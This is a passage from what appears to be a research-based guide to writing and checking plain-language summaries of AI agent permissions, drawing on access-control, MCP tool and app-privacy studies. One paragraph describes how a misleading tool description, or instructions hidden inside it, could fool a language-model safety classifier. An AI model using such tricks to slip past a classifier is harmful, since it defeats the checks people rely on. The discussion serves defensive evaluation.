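The same file always produces the same text, and anyone who doubts a line can look up the rule behind it. *Soteria* (Fu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) uses this method for agreements about sharing personal data. In one example, where a patient lets a hospital use some of his records, the generated sentence begins "Stanford Medical Center can read the age, ethnicity and PSA of Bob's EHR" (PSA is a blood-test result, and EHR means electronic health record). It then adds that the purpose must be research and the test result must be 2 or higher. Fu and colleagues concede that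 such sentences can be "verbose and clunky", but say they are guaranteed to match the code of the agreement exactly. They also call the sentences understandable, though they report no test with readers.

The guarantee is limited because Soteria doesn't verify the purpose of a request, and leaves that to whatever system identifies the requester. The words "for research" match the rule, but Bob still has to trust the hospital and that system.

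Every sentence in the office assistant's list also matches its rule, but the list as a whole is misleading. It says that the assistant cannot read payroll files and, two lines later, that it can run scripts, but it doesn't mention that a script may be able to open the payroll folder. The list has no line about deleting mail because the policy has no rule about it, so the reader has to work out that the last sentence covers it.

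Rules that override each other cause further errors. For the manager's holiday-calendar exception, the program would print a permission that never takes effect. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) gives an example from cloud storage. One rule in a musician's policy allows everyone to download every file, and another blocks everyone from downloading anything except certain songs and lyrics. Only those songs and lyrics are therefore public, but a template would start with "Anyone can download any file".

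A program can avoid these errors by first working out the combined result, as the inventory does, and then filling the template from that. But a sentence may then depend on several rules, which makes it harder to trace.

A template also loses any detail it has no gap for. Jayasundara and colleagues imagine an administrator who wants to let Bob use a computer between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. If the template has no place for hours, the administrator might leave them out and give Bob access all day. If a summary drops the hours from an allow rule, the agent seems to have more access than it does, which may cause needless worry. If it drops them from a deny rule, the reader will believe the block always applies when it doesn't.

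Conditions like this are fairly common. Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026), in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, converted 714 sentences from the requirements of health-record, course-registration and conference systems into formal rules. Of the 715 resulting permissions, 98 carried a condition. The enforcement software they used can't check conditions, so their ordinary export granted all 98 unconditionally. They recommend a stricter export that withholds those permissions and lists them for the application to check. Their system also uses a template to write rules back into English, including any conditions, so that a model can compare them with the original text.

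The other drawback is length. Seven sentences are easy to read, but a policy with a separate rule for each of the 83 tools on GitHub's server would produce 83 sentences.

### Text from a language model

A language model can make the same policy much more pleasant to read. This invented draft is typical of the style:

> The assistant can read your project files, search your mailbox and run scripts. It isn't allowed to access payroll, and it checks with you before it changes files or sends anything.

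The draft omits the default rule, so nothing in it suggests that the assistant can delete mail. "Payroll is off limits" presents a rule about reading as a general ban, although the assistant can write to that folder if a person approves. The draft also merges the rules on writing files and sending mail into one reassuring sentence that is untrue of scripts. No rule limits scripts to routine work, so that phrase makes the permission sound smaller than it is.

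In *Generation of Human Comprehensible Access Control Policies from Audit Logs*, Kumar, Sundaram and Sural (2026) tried to measure how much a model loses when it rewrites rules this way. Their system, LANTERN, is for organisations whose written policies no longer match the access people actually have, so it starts from logs of past access decisions.

The user uploads samples of the logs, along with lists of people and resources and their attributes, such as department or sensitivity. A language model writes a short program to read files in that format. An ordinary algorithm then takes a logged permission, generalises it into a rule about attributes, and refines the rule. The goal is a few simple rules that cover the logged permissions without granting many others. For example, if many Finance employees opened documents that Finance owns, the algorithm might replace those log entries with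 one rule about the department.

A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, describes the rules only after that. It is instructed to act as a cybersecurity analyst writing for business leaders and to replace technical terms with business language. Kumar and colleagues gave the rules and the finished text to another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored how well the text captured each rule.

| Rules in the set | Average score | Rules with a score of 100% |
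|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90.0% | 2 |
| 8 | 96.0% | 6 |
| 17 | 99.1% | 14 |
| 22 | 99.8% | 21 |
| 29 | 99.0% | 26 |

The smallest set did worst because Gemini had wrongly merged two overlapping rules. The other two scores in that set were perfect, so the remaining rule must have scored about 70%. An error of that size lowers the average by ten points in a set of three but only about one point in a set of 29, so individual scores are more informative than averages for comparing short policies with long ones. In the three largest sets, every rule scored at least 95%. In the set of eight, the figures imply that one rule also scored only about 70%.

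Two of the 79 rules came out badly, which is a good result for a business report. It is less reassuring for a permission summary, because if the line about payroll is wrong, someone who relies on it isn't helped by the other lines being accurate.

The scores also come from another language model, Claude, rather than from human readers. Claude scored each rule against the text, which should reveal a missing or distorted rule. But a claim with no rule behind it, like the phrase about routine work, wouldn't necessarily lower any rule's score. Kumar and colleagues used clean, synthetic logs for most of their experiments and acknowledge that real logs may be noisy or incomplete. They also note that a language model's output can vary and isn't always correct.

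For agents, a summary based on logs can also leave out permissions that have never been used. If the office assistant has never deleted a message, the summary would omit its permission to delete them, which the employee would want to know about. Rules mined from logs can miss exceptional permissions too. In one test, Kumar and colleagues simulated an organisation that granted access to each object separately. With enough data, the mined rules covered 80–89% of the logged permissions, and the researchers regard the rest as individual grants with no repeating pattern. An administrator checking an agent might be most interested in those grants.

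LANTERN does offer good evidence on how to divide the work. When Kumar and colleagues gave raw logs to a language model and asked it to find the rules itself, coverage fell sharply beyond about 500 entries. The mining algorithm handled logs of 10,000. Vatsa and colleagues found a similar weakness when they asked language models to explain 587 cloud policies. The explanations were fluent, but reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, correctly predicted whether a policy would allow a particular request only 59.1–67.9% of the time. Half of the test requests were allowed and half denied, so guessing would have scored 50%. (Their own tool, PolicySummarizer, computes what a policy allows before a model simplifies the result.)

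A writer who wants fluent text would therefore do better to give the model the finished inventory and ask it only to word the entries. The model could still merge two entries or leave one out, but it would no longer have to work out which rule takes precedence.

### One line per consequence

Someone who supervises an agent on everyday errands may care less about rules than about what could go wrong. Yan's experiment with a simulated agent used four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Applying these categories to the office assistant gives a very short summary.

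| Consequence | Office assistant |
|---|---|
| Spends money | No tool for this |
| Sends or publishes information | Asks first |
| Deletes something | Asks first |
| Accesses private information | Searches mail without asking. Cannot read payroll files |

Deletion now has its own line, although no rule mentions it. But the summary no longer mentions running scripts, because that isn't one of the four consequences. A script can delete files without asking, so "Asks first" is wrong for deletion. Yan's simulated agent had the same gap by design. Five of its 18 actions fell outside the four categories and ran automatically.

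More categories would help, but someone still has to decide which tools belong in each. Yan built a classifier for this, in which a language model reads a tool's name, description and list of accepted inputs. It records what the tool can do (including running programs), whether it handles sensitive data, and whether it affects other people, money or the physical world.

To test the classifier, Yan collected 538 tools from 36 MCP servers and selected 120, many of them for their difficulty, for three people to label independently. Yan used 20 of the labelled tools to refine the classifier's instructions and the remaining 100 to test it. The classifier assigned exactly the same action labels as the people for 69.0% of the test tools, and agreed on the main action for 90.0%.

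The lower figure matters more for a summary. If a tool mainly sends mail but can also delete it, a classifier that records only the sending gets the main action right, but the summary's line about deletion will omit the tool. An extra label also counts as a mismatch, though it would usually cause only an unnecessary warning. Simpler methods did worse. On all 120 tools, matching keywords such as "delete" gave exactly the right labels for 43.3%, compared with 72.5% for the language model.

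Yan also ran the classifier ten times on each of 20 tools, half of them chosen because they were hard to classify. The clear tools received the same labels every time, but the action labels for five of the ten difficult ones varied between runs. Two summaries of the same agent could therefore put the same tool under different headings. Yan's system stores the labels from the first run, which keeps the summary stable but also preserves any mistakes.

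Yan's simulated "never" rules let through 14% of forbidden tools because of classification mistakes, and also blocked 4% of the tools they should have left alone. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the share of forbidden tools let through to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. It couldn't catch mistakes that the classifier made with high confidence. Yan concludes that the classifier isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. A line such as "Never deletes anything" should therefore depend on a firmer limit, such as a scope that doesn't include deletion.

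All of these results come from ordinary tool descriptions. Yan did not test misleading ones, which could cause the classifier to miss more tools. A dishonest supplier might describe a tool that deletes old messages as one that "tidies your inbox", and the classifier would probably not label it as deleting anything. A supplier could also hide instructions to the classifier in the description. The people who assigned the human labels read the same descriptions and neither ran the tools nor inspected their code, so if a description had fooled both them and the classifier, Yan's test would have counted the classifier's label as correct.

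This can happen even when suppliers are honest. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions with code for tools from 2,214 servers written in Python. Of 19,200 tools, 9.93% had a description that didn't match the code, and 35% of the servers had at least one such tool. Another 11.3% of the tools had no description.

Many of these mismatches would make a summary too cautious. In the largest group, 35.4% of the cases, the description listed something the code couldn't do. But 24.8% of the cases involved side effects that the description left out, such as changing stored data or sending it elsewhere. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a weather tool that also saves each city the user asks about and reports the query to an analytics service. A classifier that read only the description would probably label the tool a harmless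 search.

Shi and colleagues used a language model to check for mismatches, and their figures are probably somewhat low. When they reviewed 400 results by hand, eight of the 200 tools the model had flagged were fine, and five of the 200 it had passed had a mismatch. Because the model passed far more tools than it flagged, missed cases would outnumber false alarms overall. Correcting for both error rates raises the share of tools with a mismatch, among those that have a description, from 11.2% to roughly 13%.

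### What the summary should contain

None of the three drafts includes how long the permissions last or how to withdraw them, because the office assistant's policy file doesn't include this information. An operator needs to know both, as well as which actions the agent can take, on which resources, when it needs approval, and what it can't do.

A summary should name actions and resources in the same sentence. Jayasundara and colleagues recount how Microsoft researchers published a link meant to let people read the code and AI models in one storage area. The link gave full access to the whole storage account, exposing 38 terabytes of data, including passwords and private messages. A summary that mentioned only the account, or only reading, would have missed half of the mistake. "Anyone with this link can read and change everything in the account" would have shown both what people could do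 and how much data they could reach.

A summary needs more than the word "ask" to describe approval points. Yan argues that people may take "ask" for a cautious middle option, although it only postpones the decision. Yan suggests showing examples of actions that would trigger a prompt and estimating how often the user would have to decide. For the office assistant, the examples could be replying to a customer and deleting an old newsletter.

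Exclusions need the most care because readers will rely on them. The writer should say an agent "cannot" do something only when every way of doing it is blocked. If a rule blocks one tool but the agent can still do the same thing another way, the summary has to mention both.

The office assistant's summary could then contain the following. It assumes, as the inventory did, that scripts can't get the assistant's mail login.

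| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Actions and resources | Reads files in Projects and searches all your mail. Runs scripts, which can read, change or delete any file your computer account allows, possibly including payroll files |
| Approval points | Asks you before it sends or deletes mail, changes files with its writing tool, or uses a tool that someone connects later |
| Exclusions | Cannot open colleagues' mailboxes. Its reading tool cannot open payroll files, but a script may be able to |
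| Duration | No end date. The access lasts until someone changes or removes it |
| How to revoke | Change the policy file to limit what the assistant does. Disconnect it in your mail account to end its access to mail |

Revoking access takes two steps here because the rules and the mail scope are separate, and a new rule does not narrow the scope.

The summary should also say what happens to data the agent has already collected. When someone withdraws permission to store their data, Soteria erases the data the permission covered and records the change. The office assistant has no such feature. If it has copied a message into a project file, the copy stays there after the employee disconnects the mailbox, until someone finds and deletes it.

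## Checking the summary against the policy

A permission summary can be checked for faithfulness by comparing the set of requests that the policy permits with the set that the summary conveys as permitted. The policy's set should come from the finished inventory, so that it reflects scripts, scopes and defaults as well as the written rules. A request that the summary doesn't mention counts as not conveyed.

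### Omissions and false permissions

The sets can differ in two ways. An omission is a request that the policy permits but the summary doesn't present as permitted, including any that the summary describes as forbidden. A false permission is a request that the summary presents as permitted but the policy doesn't permit.

Suppose the policy permits 60 requests, the summary conveys 50, and 45 are in both sets. The summary then has 15 omissions and 5 false permissions, and the two sets together contain 65 different requests.

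| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 45 of the 65 requests in either set | 69% |
| Omissions | 15 of the 60 requests the policy permits | 25% |
| False permissions | 5 of the 50 requests the summary conveys | 10% |

Overlap, which statisticians call Jaccard similarity, reaches 100% only when the two sets are identical. Overlap doesn't show which kind of error the summary makes. If a policy permits 65 requests and the summary conveys 45 of them and nothing else, the overlap is also 69%, but every error makes the agent look more limited than it is. False permissions more often cause needless worry, or lead someone to count on the agent for a job it can't do.

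An agent rule can allow a request, require approval for it, or block it, so the summary has to be compared with the policy twice. The first comparison covers all requests that can happen, with or without approval, and the second covers only those that can happen without approval. The earlier example, "Asks before it uses your mail", passes the first comparison but fails the second because the office assistant searches mail without asking.

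### Weighting errors by harm

A summary that conveys 59 of the 60 permitted requests, and nothing false, has an overlap of 98%. If the missing request is deleting the whole mailbox, the summary fails to warn the employee about a serious risk despite its high score.

One remedy is to weight each request by the harm it could do. If deleting the mailbox counts as 100 and every other request as 1, the permitted requests add up to 159 and the summary conveys 59 of that, or 37%. *Disclosure Divergence* (2026) applies a similar idea to phone apps. It ranks mismatches between an app's privacy policy and its data-safety label by a risk score that gives more weight to sensitive data.

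The weights are a matter of judgment, though, and they greatly affect the score. If deleting the mailbox has a weight of 10, the same summary scores 86%. It may be simpler to list the outcomes that matter most, such as deleting, spending and sending, and reject any summary that misstates one, whatever its overall score.

The score also depends on how finely the checker divides requests. If reading each of 1,000 project files counts as a separate request, a summary could leave out searching, sending and deleting mail and still score above 99%.

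### PolicySummarizer

Vatsa and colleagues built this kind of comparison into PolicySummarizer, their tool for cloud policies. It works in five steps, which the musician's policy from the previous section can illustrate.

1. The tool translates the policy into a logical formula that is true only of the requests the policy allows. At least one rule must allow the request, and no rule may deny it.
2. From the formula it builds an automaton, a simple machine that reads a request character by character and then accepts or rejects it. The automaton accepts exactly the requests that the policy allows.
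3. It sets aside everything except the resource, such as the path of a file, and extracts a pattern that matches every path the automaton accepts. This pattern is exact but can be unreadable. For the musician's policy, it had over 4,000 characters.
4. A language model rewrites the pattern in a shorter form. For the musician, the result was `(mp3s/A1/.*mp3)|(lyrics/A1/.*txt)`, which matches the songs in one folder and the lyrics in another.
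5. The tool counts the paths that both patterns match and divides by the number that either matches. If this overlap is below a threshold set by the user, the tool discards the model's version and returns the long, exact pattern.

If the user sets the threshold at 1.0, a poor simplification makes the result harder to read but not less accurate, at least for paths up to the maximum length the tool counts. Vatsa and colleagues recommend that threshold for high-stakes reviews.

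The researchers tested PolicySummarizer on 546 policies for Amazon's cloud, 100 for Microsoft's and 100 for Google's. They asked the model, Claude Sonnet 4, for five simplifications of each policy and kept the best. The average overlap was 0.93, but no policy scored between 0.90 and 0.95. The simplification was an exact match for 689 of the 746 policies (92%) and had no or negligible overlap for 34. With any sensible threshold, users would see the exact pattern instead of the simplification for those 34.

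The Amazon policies were also less varied than you would expect from their number. Vatsa and colleagues started with 41 policies from user forums and produced the rest by altering them. For Microsoft and Google, they paired the companies' built-in roles with invented users and resources.

The overlap score also has a weakness, because it can be high even when a simplification leaves out a whole folder. For Amazon policies, the tool counts every possible path of up to 100 characters. In the musician's policy, the path to the songs folder is two characters shorter than the path to the lyrics folder, so song names can be two characters longer. With about 95 printable characters to choose from, there are roughly 9,000 times as many possible song paths as lyric paths. By this rough calculation, a simplification that left out the lyrics would score above 99.9%, and only a threshold of 1.0 would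 be sure to catch it.

PolicySummarizer's output is still a pattern, which a developer can read but most office workers can't. Someone has to turn it into a sentence, and the tool doesn't check that sentence. The tool also reports only resources, so its output doesn't distinguish an agent that can read a folder from one that can empty it. Vatsa and colleagues say the method could be extended to actions and conditions.

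### Permissions that formal analysis can't settle

This kind of analysis needs rules that give a definite answer to every request. Rules about tool names, folder paths or the first word of a command come close, so a similar analysis should work for much of a coding agent's policy file, although Vatsa and colleagues tested only cloud policies.

For other agent permissions, a checker can't compute exactly what is allowed. These include the classifier's rules in Claude Code's auto mode, ChatGPT's "Allow low-risk actions" setting, and an instruction such as "don't push" typed into a conversation. The checker can test a summary of these permissions against examples but can't prove that it covers every case.

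Scripts cause a different problem. A formula can establish that the office assistant may run a script, but the effects depend on what the script contains. In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that even an accurate list of an agent skill's tools can't establish the limits of what the agent does through a command line or a script. They found evidence that half of the 6,309 skills they examined could run shell commands. For scripts, the checker has to rely on the account and sandbox limits recorded in the inventory.

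### Cheaper checks

A writer without a formal tool can give only the summary to another person, or to a language model in a fresh conversation, and ask them to reconstruct the policy from it. Differences between the reconstructed policy and the original point to places where the summary lost or changed something.

Vatsa and colleagues ran this test on the same 587 cloud policies, having each language model rebuild the policies from its own explanations. Most of the reasoning models produced an equivalent policy 86–94% of the time, but one, a Claude model, did so only 36% of the time. For models without a reasoning mode, the rate was 15–46%. The researchers also had each model explain the rebuilt policy and compared that text with the first explanation. For the reasoning models, the two texts were 91–96% similar on average, even when many of the policies differed, so similar wording is poor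 evidence that two policies match.

Passing the test doesn't prove that an explanation is useful either. Grok 3 rebuilt 93.7% of the policies correctly but predicted the outcome of only 67.9% of individual requests. A model can probably translate each rule into prose and back without working out what the rules do together. The misleading list in the previous section, which had one sentence per rule, would easily pass this test.

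A failed rebuild is also ambiguous, because the summary may be vague or the rebuilder may have guessed badly. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models*, Vatsa, Patel and Eiers (2025) had a software engineer write a loose description of each of 47 cloud policies. GPT-4, now an old model, then built a policy from each description. In most cases, the original and rebuilt policies each allowed something the other didn't. The researchers attributed this to imprecise descriptions, and GPT-4 did better when the engineer used a fixed, structured format.

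Test requests are better at exposing mistakes about combined effects. The checker writes down particular actions, works out the correct outcome for each from the inventory, and asks someone who has only the summary to predict the outcomes. The five requests below test the previous section's example of a summary that a language model might write for the office assistant. The correct outcomes assume that neither the computer account nor a sandbox stops the script.

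| Test request | Correct outcome | Outcome according to the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Search mail for an invoice | Allow | Allow |
| Open a payroll file with the reading tool | Deny | Deny |
| Save a new file in the payroll folder with the writing tool | Ask | Deny |
| Delete an old newsletter | Ask | Not mentioned |
| Overwrite a project file with a script | Allow | Ask |

The summary fails on the last three, and each time it makes the assistant look more restricted than it is.

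The choice of requests matters more than their number. A checker who picks 20 of 60 permitted requests at random has only a one-in-three chance of including mailbox deletion. It is safer to include every serious action first, then requests on either side of each exception, and to use random requests only to estimate how common the remaining errors are.

Finding no errors in a random sample also leaves room for errors in the rest. Pandey and colleagues read 140 skills that their scanner had judged harmless and found no missed threats. With 95% confidence, the scanner's miss rate is therefore at most about 2.1%. By the same calculation, 20 correct answers out of 20 are compatible with an error rate of up to 14%.

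If a language model does the checking, the wording of the question can change the result. Shi and colleagues tested this on the 400 tools they had reviewed by hand. When they asked a model whether a tool's description was consistent with its code, it caught only 47% of the mismatches. When they asked whether the two were inconsistent, it caught all of them, but about a fifth of its alarms were false. Their own checker asks both questions and has the model settle any disagreement. It caught 97% of the mismatches, and 4% of its alarms were false. The 97% overstates how well the checker does overall, because half of the sample consisted of tools it had already flagged. Its error rates suggest that it caught about 83% of the mismatches among all the tools with descriptions.

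All of these checks need repeating whenever the policy, a scope, the agent's mode or a supplier's tool list changes. Comparing the old policy with the new one can save work. The checker looks for anything that is newly permitted or no longer permitted. If there is nothing, the edit changed only the wording and the summary can stay as it is.

PolicySummarizer can make this comparison too. Vatsa and colleagues paired 546 altered cloud policies with their originals. The altered version was more permissive in 302 pairs and less permissive in 48, while in 44 each version allowed something the other didn't. The two were equivalent in 126 pairs, and the analysis ran out of time on the remaining 26. The alterations were artificial, so these numbers don't show how real edits turn out. When the language model simplified the description of newly allowed requests, its version had no overlap with the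 correct answer in 25 of 340 cases. Checking the model's output matters here as well, because newly allowed requests are the ones a reviewer most needs to see.

### When descriptions don't match behaviour

A summary can match the policy and still be wrong about the agent, because a tool may do things its description leaves out. Researchers have studied this gap in phone apps for more than a decade. Wen traces the work back to WHYPER (2013), which used language processing to check whether an Android app's description explained why the app needed a sensitive permission. A year later, AutoCog extended the idea under the name "description-to-permission fidelity" and measured it across 45,811 Android apps. Many of the apps' descriptions explained their permissions poorly.

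App stores later introduced privacy labels, which are short, standard statements of what data an app collects. Several teams audited these labels and reported the results in *Data Safety vs. App Privacy* (2023), *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023) and *PrivPRISM* (2026).

| Comparison | Sample | Result | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| iOS label and the app's behaviour | 5,102 apps | 67% inconsistent | *Data Safety vs. App Privacy* |
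| iOS label that claims no data collection and the app's code | Apps with that claim, among 1,759 analysed | 80% contained a tracker library | *Honesty is the Best Policy* |
| iOS label and the app's privacy policy | The 29.6% of 354,725 apps that had both | 88% had possible discrepancies | *Data Safety vs. App Privacy* |
| Android label and the app's data practices | Nearly 5,000 apps | 81% misrepresented | *PrivPRISM* |
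| iOS and Android labels for the same app | Over 100,000 apps | 60% inconsistent | *PrivPRISM* |

The first of these audits is the strongest evidence because the researchers examined what the apps did. An app may contain a tracker library that doesn't collect anything. Comparing a label with a privacy policy, or with another label, can show that the two disagree but not which is wrong. Even so, the audits give little reason to trust a short description just because a platform requires it.

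Agent tools often have little description to check. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) classified the descriptions of 1,856 MCP tools. About 65% gave only the tool's basic function, and 7% included information relevant to security. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) randomly sampled working servers from an MCP registry and found that 58.8% of 2,766 tools had none of the protocol's optional hints.

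A hint may also be set on a tool it doesn't apply to. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) covers 98,291 tools from servers in the official registry, as they stood in late July. The hint for destructive actions was set on 65.8% of them, but it doesn't apply to tools that are also labelled read-only. That left 12.9% of tools with a meaningful value, and only 3.1% were marked as destructive. Nobody ran the tools, so it isn't known how many others can destroy something.

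Studies of agent skills go further and compare descriptions with the code. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Skill Descriptions Tell the Truth?*, had two people independently review 4,556 skills that contain code. In 9.4% of them, the code went beyond what the description covered. In another 24.3%, the description was just less detailed than the code, which the researchers don't count as a mismatch.

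The same distinction helps when checking a permission summary. If a skill is described as producing a report on some local files, the description needn't name the file where the report is saved. But if the skill also reads a password or access key and sends it to an outside service, the description should mention that. Leaving this out was the most common mismatch He and colleagues found, accounting for 212 of the 413 cases they sorted by type.

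Skill developers can also list the tools a skill uses, and Pandey and colleagues compared those lists with what the skills appeared able to do. Only 770 of 6,061 skills had a list, and 59% of the lists understated the skill's abilities. In earlier systems such as Android, the usual mistake was to request more access than an app needed. Pandey and colleagues attribute the difference to enforcement. An Android app can't use a permission it hasn't requested, whereas a skill's list only removes approval prompts for the tools on it and doesn't restrict the others.

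The 59% is much higher than He and colleagues' 9.4% partly because Pandey and colleagues checked only a short list of tools, not the whole description. They also used a language model to infer what each skill could do. When they ran the skills once in a sandbox, only about one in twelve used a shell command, although half seemed able to. One run exercises only a small part of a skill, so the sandbox figure is a minimum.

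Automated checkers are better at detecting that a description doesn't match behaviour than at locating the mismatch. Meng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SkillConsist*, tested their checker on 633 skills, including 133 from a collection built to study attacks. The checker looks for behaviour that contradicts the description, promised behaviour that is missing, and behaviour the description leaves out. It identified 89% of the skills with a mismatch, and 87% of its alarms were correct. But it located only 58% of the individual mismatches, and about a third of its findings at that level were wrong. A person would still have to work out which sentence to correct.

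The list on the policy side can be incomplete too, if a program compiled it. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) describes a study in which two people went through 40 software repositories by hand and found 319 MCP tools that could do something destructive. The study's automated extractor had found 188 of them and flagged only 54 as destructive. A summary that warned about only those 54 would have matched the extractor's list of destructive tools.

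## Choosing words and layout that readers understand

A permission summary can match both the policy and the agent's behaviour, yet readers can still misunderstand it. Most research on how people read this kind of text predates AI agents and concerns phone apps, website privacy policies and access to computer files. Comparing these with agent permissions is reasonable up to a point, because in each case someone reads a short description and must work out what a program or company can do.

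### What Android users thought permissions meant

For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users, recruited through advertisements in phone apps. In a separate study, they met 25 other users in a coffee shop, watched them install apps on their own phones, and asked them to explain the permissions of an app they already used.

At the time, Google's app store listed an app's permissions on the last page before installation. Each permission had a large category heading, a smaller label, and a longer explanation that opened when the user tapped the permission. Users could accept the whole list or cancel the installation.

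Few people read the list of permissions when they install an app. In the survey, 17.5% of respondents said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed one. In the coffee shop, 4 of 24 people (17%) looked at the list, ten knew it existed but didn't look, and ten had never noticed it.

Understanding was poor too. Each survey respondent got three multiple-choice questions, drawn at random from a set of eleven, about what different permissions allowed an app to do. Of the 302 people who answered all three, eight (2.6%) got them all right. The average score was 21%.

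| Category heading | Label | Completely correct | A common mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your personal information | Read calendar events | 45.5% | It can add events (11.4%) |
| Your messages | Read SMS or MMS | 31.2% | It can read email (38.5%) |
| Services that cost you money | Directly call phone numbers | 19.3% | It can charge purchases to a credit card (31.8%) |
| Phone calls | Read phone state and identity | 4.7% | It can see who you have called (43.0%) |

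An answer counted as correct only if it included every correct choice and no wrong ones, which made the last question in the table harder because it had two correct choices. Across the whole survey, 53% of answers contained at least one correct choice, so many people had a rough idea of a permission but were wrong about exactly what it allowed. That is still a serious failure for a permission summary, because the operator needs to know whether "mail access" includes deleting mail.

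People who had owned an Android phone for longer did no better. Even respondents who said they had looked at permissions before installing an app scored only 30%, compared with 19% for the rest.

Google has since replaced that installation screen. Since Android 6.0, released in 2015, apps have asked for the most sensitive permissions while running, and users can refuse one and keep the app. The attention figures are therefore a poor guide to today's phones. The misreadings are more likely to recur with agents, because short labels and broad headings caused them, and agent products use both.

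### Headings, terms and consequences

Felt and colleagues blamed many of the mistakes on the category headings, which were in much larger type than the labels. In the coffee shop, 29% of people's descriptions made a permission sound broader than it was, and the heading could have caused all but three of those errors. One person saw "Read contact data" under a heading about personal information and thought the app could get his passwords.

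The four-line summary of the office assistant, which sorted its tools by consequence, could cause the same problem. Under the heading "Accesses private information", a reader might take "Searches mail" as just one example and assume that the assistant also sees calendars or saved passwords. "Your mail" would be a safer heading because it names only the resource.

People may not understand a permission even when its label uses familiar words. Of the 11 people who tried to explain the permission to read contacts, none gave a completely correct answer. One participant knew the labels only "in terms of the face value of the words" and couldn't say what they meant in practice. People understood general computing ideas, such as internet access and storage, better than terms specific to phones.

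Agent products use specialised terms such as "connector" and "scope". "Workspace" looks like an ordinary word, but in Codex it also covers temporary folders. A summary should briefly explain such terms where they appear, since readers may not look elsewhere. Felt and colleagues never saw anyone read Google's longer explanations, although they were only one tap away.

They recommended that warnings describe risks rather than resources. Most Android labels named a part of the phone and left users to work out what could go wrong. For example, they suggested replacing "full Internet access" with "use your data plan".

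Following this advice can also hide risks. The new wording in that example is clearer about one risk, a larger phone bill, but it leaves out a worse one, that the app can send the user's information to its developer. Felt and colleagues didn't test the replacement on readers. An agent may use the same access in many ways, so naming a single risk would leave out even more. It seems better to name both the resource and the consequence, as in these rewordings for the office assistant.

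| Draft wording | How someone might misread it | Clearer wording |
|---|---|---|
| Has access to mail | It can only read mail, or only the messages you show it | Searches all your mail without asking. Asks before it sends or deletes a message |
| Runs scripts | A technical detail that doesn't affect your files | Runs small programs that can read, change or delete your files without asking |
| Payroll is off limits | It cannot see salaries | Its reading tool cannot open payroll files, but a script may be able to |
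| The default applies to other tools | It cannot use other tools | Asks before it uses any tool not listed here |

The clearer versions are longer, and a summary can't give every permission this much space. Felt and colleagues recommended hiding permissions that carry no clear risk, such as connecting to a Bluetooth device, because people who see warnings about harmless things learn to ignore the rest. A summary could leave out a tool that only tells the time. But the writer should be stricter about what counts as harmless for an agent. Even permission to open any web page may let an agent send out something it has read, because a web address can carry data.

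### Saying what the agent cannot do

After people in the coffee shop read through an app's permissions, Felt and colleagues asked them whether the app could send text messages without their knowledge. Only 9 of 25 answered correctly, which was no better than guessing.

Most had picked an app without permission to send texts, but 11 of those 21 people thought it could send them. Some believed that permission to use the internet or to read the phone's state allowed this. One of the 11, who had a little experience developing Android apps, said he didn't know whether texting needed its own permission.

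His uncertainty was reasonable, because you can learn something from a missing permission only if you know that it exists, and Android had 134 permissions. Felt and colleagues suggested cutting the list until people could remember it. That isn't possible for agents in general, because anyone can write a new tool and give it any name. A summary therefore has to state important exclusions outright.

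The opposite mistake was rarer but more dangerous. Four people had picked an app that could send texts, and three of them said it couldn't. One knew her app sent messages but believed it would always need her approval first. Someone used to an agent that asks before sending could easily assume a new one does too, so "without asking" is worth writing out even where it seems obvious.

Reading the labels correctly didn't always give the right answer either. In their question about the camera permission, Felt and colleagues included seeing and deleting other apps' pictures among the choices they intended to be wrong. They then discovered that any app could do both without any permission. A reader who took "Take pictures" literally would have underestimated what the app could do, and rewording that label wouldn't have helped, because the access didn't come from the camera permission.

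### Short sentences and reading scores

Writers often use a readability formula to check whether a text is plain enough. The Flesch-Kincaid grade level, one of the commonest, estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs:

0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

An experiment with developers suggests that few can meet even this simple standard without help. In *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (Nahar, Omar and colleagues, 2025), 194 graduate students wrote explanations for an imaginary device that uses machine learning to screen diabetic patients for eye disease. Most had already worked, interned or done research as data scientists or software engineers. Each spent about eight hours on the task and explained both the device in general and one patient's result.

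A written policy specified what to include. In the first of two experiments, the researchers varied the policy's length and stated purpose across six versions, but these changes made little difference. In the second, 70 students received grades for following the policy. The longer version required language at an eighth-grade level, roughly that of a 13-year-old, for anyone without training.

Only four of the explanations of a patient's result met that level, and no student met it in both explanations. When their work was graded, students complied better with most of the requirements, but not with the one for plain language. In their self-assessments, students often claimed to have followed requirements that they had clearly missed, though many admitted that they didn't know how to write accessibly. One argued that "perfect English and documentation skills aren't typically required of software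 experts".

The solutions had problems besides long words. Nahar and colleagues judged that about 88% of them would make no sense to someone without expertise in machine learning. Almost half of the explanations for patients highlighted parts of an eye scan without describing why those parts mattered. Only a few covered what the result meant for the patient or what to do next. A permission prompt that shows an exact command but not its effect has the same weakness, because it gives the reader the detail a developer would want.

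The researchers made these judgements themselves and acknowledge that they may be harsher than ordinary readers. No patients or nurses tried the explanations. The students also had less contact with doctors than a team building a real device would. Still, a developer who writes a permission summary without training or feedback from readers could easily make the same mistakes.

A good reading score wouldn't prove that a summary works, either. The office assistant example earlier included the sentence "Deletion has no rule of its own, so the default applies." It has 11 words and 15 syllables, so its grade level is about 4.8, well within the eighth-grade limit. But it can leave readers believing that the assistant can't delete mail. "The assistant cannot permanently delete attachments" is hard to misread, yet it has 15 syllables in only six words and scores above grade 16, the level of a university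 graduate. (The formula is meant for longer passages, and a permission summary may be too short for it to work well.)

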